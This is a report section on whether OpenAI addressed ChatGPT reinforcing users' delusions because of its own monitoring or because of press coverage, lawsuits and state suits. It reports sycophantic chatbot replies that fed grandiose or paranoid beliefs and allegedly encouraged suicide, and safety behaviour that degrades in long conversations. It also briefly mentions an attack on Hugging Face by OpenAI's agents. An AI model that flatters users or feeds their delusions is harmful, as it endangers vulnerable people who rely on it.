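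Olsen and colleagues, a Danish group, searched the case notes of a large psychiatric service for mentions of chatbots. The group includes Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who raised the possibility of chatbot-related delusions in 2023. Among tens of thousands of patients, they found a few dozen whose notes suggested that chatbot use had done harm, most often by worsening delusions. These notes are stronger evidence than news stories that the problem reaches ordinary clinics, because staff wrote them while treating patients, not for a lawsuit or an article.

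The Danish figures do not measure the rate of harm. Staff write about chatbots only when the subject comes up, and in 2024 few would have thought to ask, so the search must have missed cases. It also could not find people who never sought treatment. Because all the patients already had psychiatric care, the review is more informative about delusions that a chatbot worsened than about delusions that it started. The review also could not show how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot.

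A similar search of later notes could help show whether OpenAI's changes reduced the harm, but nobody appears to have done one. Researchers would compare how often chatbots appeared in new patients' delusions before and after August 2025, separating ChatGPT users from users of chatbots that had improved less. If the changes worked, the proportion should have fallen among ChatGPT users and held steady or risen among the others. Clinicians became more alert to the problem during the same months, which would raise the counts in both groups, so comparing the groups would be more informative than looking at either trend alone.

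## What made developers act

OpenAI first heard about chatbot-reinforced delusions from its users because it wasn't looking for them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. If OpenAI fixed this harm only because reporters and lawyers forced it to, the optimists' assumption that developers notice harms and then fix them needs an important qualification.

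### What OpenAI was looking for

All three searches were for people doing something forbidden, and the law required the search for child exploitation. A user who believed that ChatGPT had chosen him to save the world broke no rule, so none of the searches would have found him.

Other safeguards depended on someone stating a danger. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company had trained its models since early 2023 to refuse instructions for self-harm and to steer people towards help. If a user seemed to be planning to hurt someone else, a small team reviewed the conversation and could ban the user or tell the police. To protect users' privacy, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police. Privacy is also a reason to hesitate before scanning conversations for signs of mental illness, but OpenAI was already scanning them for other purposes.

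OpenAI's staff identified the problem by piecing together clues. Only one of these, the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the company's own work, and it did not cover false beliefs.

The best evidence that OpenAI acted before anyone sued is a June 2025 presentation on vulnerable users by Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Adam Raine's parents did not sue until late August, so their suit cannot have prompted this work. Press coverage might have, since Rolling Stone had published its article on delusions in May.

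By late August OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 gave over 25 per cent fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies, so it must have had some way of testing such replies before the suit. It was testing them before it had estimated how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania, which Heidecke's team did only after GPT-5 came out.

### Pressure and response

The table sets the main episodes of outside pressure beside what OpenAI did next, and beside any sign that it had already started.

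| Outside pressure | OpenAI's next steps | Signs of earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Users mock the flattering update, April 2025 | Restores the late-March version from 28 April | Staff had discussed sycophancy before the release |
| First press reports of delusions, May–June 2025 | Adds break reminders on 4 August and releases GPT-5 on 7 August | Altman had asked colleagues in March to look into users' emails |
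| The Raine family's suit, 26 August 2025 | Admits weaknesses the same day; adds parental controls on 29 September; updates GPT-5 on 3 October | OpenAI was already working on the update |
| Seven suits in November and a letter from 42 state attorneys general in December 2025 | Introduces age prediction and withdraws GPT-4o in early 2026 | OpenAI had already promised age checks and had tried to retire GPT-4o |
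| Florida's suit, June 2026 | Releases a separate ChatGPT for teenagers on 18 August | OpenAI had planned a more restrictive model for teenagers since 2025 |
| Suits by eight states, 14 October 2026 | Announces more protections for teenagers on 30 October | The teenagers' version was already two months old |

OpenAI had usually begun relevant work before outside pressure came. It wrote in its plan of 2 September 2025 that the work had "already been underway". But a company of its size nearly always has some relevant work under way, and outside pressure can still affect which project it finishes first. The order of events therefore doesn't show how long each change would have taken if nobody had complained.

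OpenAI's post of 26 August is direct evidence that pressure changed the timing of at least one step. The company wrote that it had meant to say more about users in distress after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had persuaded it to speak sooner. Outside events therefore brought forward the public statement, though not necessarily the repair. In the same post, OpenAI described a user who has not slept for two nights and announces that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. It admitted that ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce it, and said it was working on an update to GPT-5 that would bring such a person back to reality. OpenAI released that update on 3 October. Since the company was already working on it in August, the Raine suit may have sped up the update but did not prompt it.

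OpenAI also admitted that its safeguards work best in short exchanges. ChatGPT might give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide, then break its own rules many messages later, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". A spokesperson repeated this to reporters the next day, and Gizmodo put it in a headline, *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time", so it knew before the suit, and critics can fairly ask why it told users only after a death and a lawsuit.

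Allen Frances, a psychiatrist and the likely writer of Psychiatric Times' *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025), concluded that press coverage had shamed OpenAI into acting. He predicted that AI companies would regulate themselves "only if media shaming and class action lawsuits force it". He based this on OpenAI's history and commercial interests, without evidence from inside the company. Heidecke's presentation suggests that some staff did not need to be shamed into acting. Frances also thought that bad motives would not matter if patients ended up safer, as long as the company stayed frightened.

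Pressure seems to have had more influence over which harms OpenAI worked on. After the Raine suit, many of its new safeguards dealt with suicide and with children, and OpenAI conceded in August 2025 that its first measures had prioritized acute self-harm over other kinds of distress. A dead teenager's parents make sympathetic plaintiffs, and their case is easy to explain. An adult who spent a month believing he had broken the internet is a less obvious victim, although his experience may be much more common.

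### The lawsuits

The seven suits filed in November 2025 cannot have prompted the October update, because they came at least a month after it. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project brought them, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Four of the suits concerned people who had died, aged between 17 and 48. Their families accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law against deliberately encouraging suicide, according to Spill's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The other plaintiffs included Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, who survived delusions.

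OpenAI denies the Raine family's allegations. It told the court that if Adam's death could be attributed to any cause, that cause was partly or wholly his own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. In February 2026 OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement, saying that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances, and promised to keep improving ChatGPT whatever happened in court.

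Lawsuits are also a slow way to discover a harm. Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old from Alabama, began using ChatGPT in December 2024 for emails and expenses. She died in June 2025 after walking into traffic. Dupré (2026) reports in *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide of Woman Who Walked Into Traffic* that her family allege GPT-4o fed her grandiose religious delusions and encouraged her suicide. They sued in June 2026, a year after her death and four months after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. Their suit may win compensation or deter other companies, but it came too late to warn OpenAI about GPT-4o.

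State officials became involved later still. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to several chatbot makers, including OpenAI, about flattering and delusional replies. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. They mainly allege that OpenAI claimed ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful, especially to children. Encouraging paranoia and delusions is one of several alleged harms, along with bad medical advice and help with violence. The eight states filed separately, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they share lawyers and that large parts of their complaints are identical, so the suits should not count as eight independent investigations.

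According to Geo News (2026), the states want penalties, damages, the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, and court orders changing how ChatGPT treats young users. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values, a demand that has little to do with delusions.

OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children and would keep improving them, and it argued for policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company". It told Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. That average is a poor guide to the few who spend hours on it, who are most at risk. All the incidents in the complaints may predate the teenagers' version of August 2026, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI,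 saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), though the states doubt that the current product is any safer.

Oregon followed on 17 November, suing OpenAI for $2.035 billion. Its attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said no particular incident in Oregon had led to the suit, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). His office was reacting to cases elsewhere in the country. California had sued OpenAI a day earlier, but over the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

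### What courts and lawmakers have decided

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused any of these harms. In February, a California court grouped twelve of the private suits under a single judge, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Plaintiffs have since filed many more.

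The rulings so far have been procedural. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself, and his family allege that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss or pause their suit because of a related case in state court. The judge refused in April 2026, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports, but did not decide whether the family's account was true.

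A court intervened quickly for the woman who says she had warned OpenAI about a stalker. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep the man's account blocked and hand over his chat logs. OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, and the woman sued a day later. Her lawyer claims that OpenAI refused to act "for months", according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The chat logs and her earlier messages to the company may show which side is right.

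Both the families and the states are relying mostly on old laws about defective products and misleading advertising. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) observe in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the eight states did not wait for federal rules on AI. Some states have passed their own laws. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, but not to look for delusions.

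### Other developers

Anthropic is the best evidence that a developer can start work on this problem without a scandal. Its test for sycophancy dated from 2022, and by August 2025 its published instructions for Claude told the model not to reinforce the beliefs of users showing signs of mania or psychosis. The Psychiatric Times article complained that month that no other big AI company had followed OpenAI's example, which was unfair to Anthropic. Anthropic had attracted much less attention over this harm than OpenAI, though its staff could read the alarming stories about ChatGPT.

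Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, changed its policy on minors after families sued. The first prominent suit, over a teenager's death, came in October 2024. A year later the company announced it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 it agreed to settle several suits over teenagers' mental health, according to AI Productivity. Settlements set no precedent, so these don't establish what the law requires of other companies. The suits were mainly about attachment, sexual content and suicide rather than delusions.

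Meta moved faster, under pressure from the press. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Within weeks Meta said it was training the chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss suicide and self-harm with them. It made no comparable announcement about adults with delusions. Its $18 billion settlement with nearly every state in August 2026 concerned Facebook and Instagram.

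The best public evidence on Google and xAI comes from DelusionEval, on which Google's newer models had mixed results and xAI's did badly. The scores cannot show how hard either company tried to fix the problem.

This comparison gives some support to the idea that pressure makes developers act. OpenAI has faced the most lawsuits over delusions, and GPT-5.4 endorsed them far less often than any Claude, Gemini or Grok model in the same test. But OpenAI also had the most users, and so the most conversations from which to learn what goes wrong. Having more users would also lead to more lawsuits, so the same pattern could appear even if the lawsuits had no effect on its engineers.

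### Whether outside pressure is part of the method

Optimists can argue that reporters, courts and regulators are part of iterative deployment, since developers can learn about harms from news stories and lawsuits. OpenAI itself wanted gradual release to give people time to work out what they want from AI, and a society does much of that through its newspapers and courts. Independent investigators, rather than airlines, examine plane crashes, and nobody takes this as a sign that flying is badly run. Critics can reply that regulators must also approve an airliner before it carries passengers.

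The Reddit users who described their partners' delusions gave OpenAI information. When the Raines sued, OpenAI already knew that some users were in crisis, and the suit mainly gave it a stronger incentive to act. Better monitoring can help a company learn of harms with fewer victims having to report them, but it will not help much if the company knows about a harm and acts only under pressure. OpenAI seems to have both lacked information and been slow to act on what it knew, since it did not look for signs of distress among users in early 2025 and later restored GPT-4o for paying customers after admitting the model's faults.

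Critics also object to the number of people who must be harmed before the public hears of a problem. If one victim in a hundred ends up in a newspaper or a lawsuit, then on average a hundred people will have been harmed by the time the first case becomes public. That takes about three days if a chatbot harms a thousand people a month, and ten months if it harms ten a month. A wider release makes the first case public sooner, but the average number of victims by then stays the same. Only better monitoring, or victims who are more willing to complain, can reduce that number. Rayfield made a similar complaint when he announced Oregon's suit, calling it unfortunate that it takes suicides and violence to make people "open their eyes", according to Legal Reader's *Oregon Sues OpenAI for Endangering Child and Misleading Parents*.

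Iterative deployment is weakest at correcting harms when almost no victims come forward. Delusional spirals left unusually good evidence, because ChatGPT keeps a written record that survivors and families could give to reporters. The eight states also accuse ChatGPT of weakening its users' critical thinking. If that is happening, there is no specific date or dramatic transcript to point to, and the people affected may not notice the harm, in which case no family would sue over it.

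Lawsuits can also discourage the openness needed to correct harms. The October complaints quote OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face attack as evidence against it, so its lawyers may advise it to disclose less next time. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would never publish.

### Evidence that could settle it

OpenAI's internal records from 2025 would be the best evidence of what made the company act, and the California cases may make some of them public. If the October update had a team, a budget and a target date before the first press reports in May, OpenAI's own monitoring deserves much of the credit. If the project had no staff until reporters started calling, outside pressure deserves more. Records from the days around 26 August would show whether managers reassigned staff or changed deadlines after the Raine suit.

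Researchers could also compare this correction with how OpenAI handled faults that no outsider had complained about. A company that fixes these just as quickly does not need outside pressure to act. But outsiders rarely learn of such faults, and a company choosing which ones to publish would probably pick those it fixed quickly. The regular public reports that Steven Adler proposed would be more reliable if they had to cover every kind of harm the company tracks, including those that had grown worse.

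The next unfamiliar harm will be a better test of iterative deployment than delusions were, because OpenAI now searches conversations for suicide and self-harm and has tests for delusions. If OpenAI announces a new kind of harm, with figures, before a reporter or victim does, that would be good evidence for the optimists' view that iterative deployment corrects harms quickly. The victim of the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 disclosed it first.
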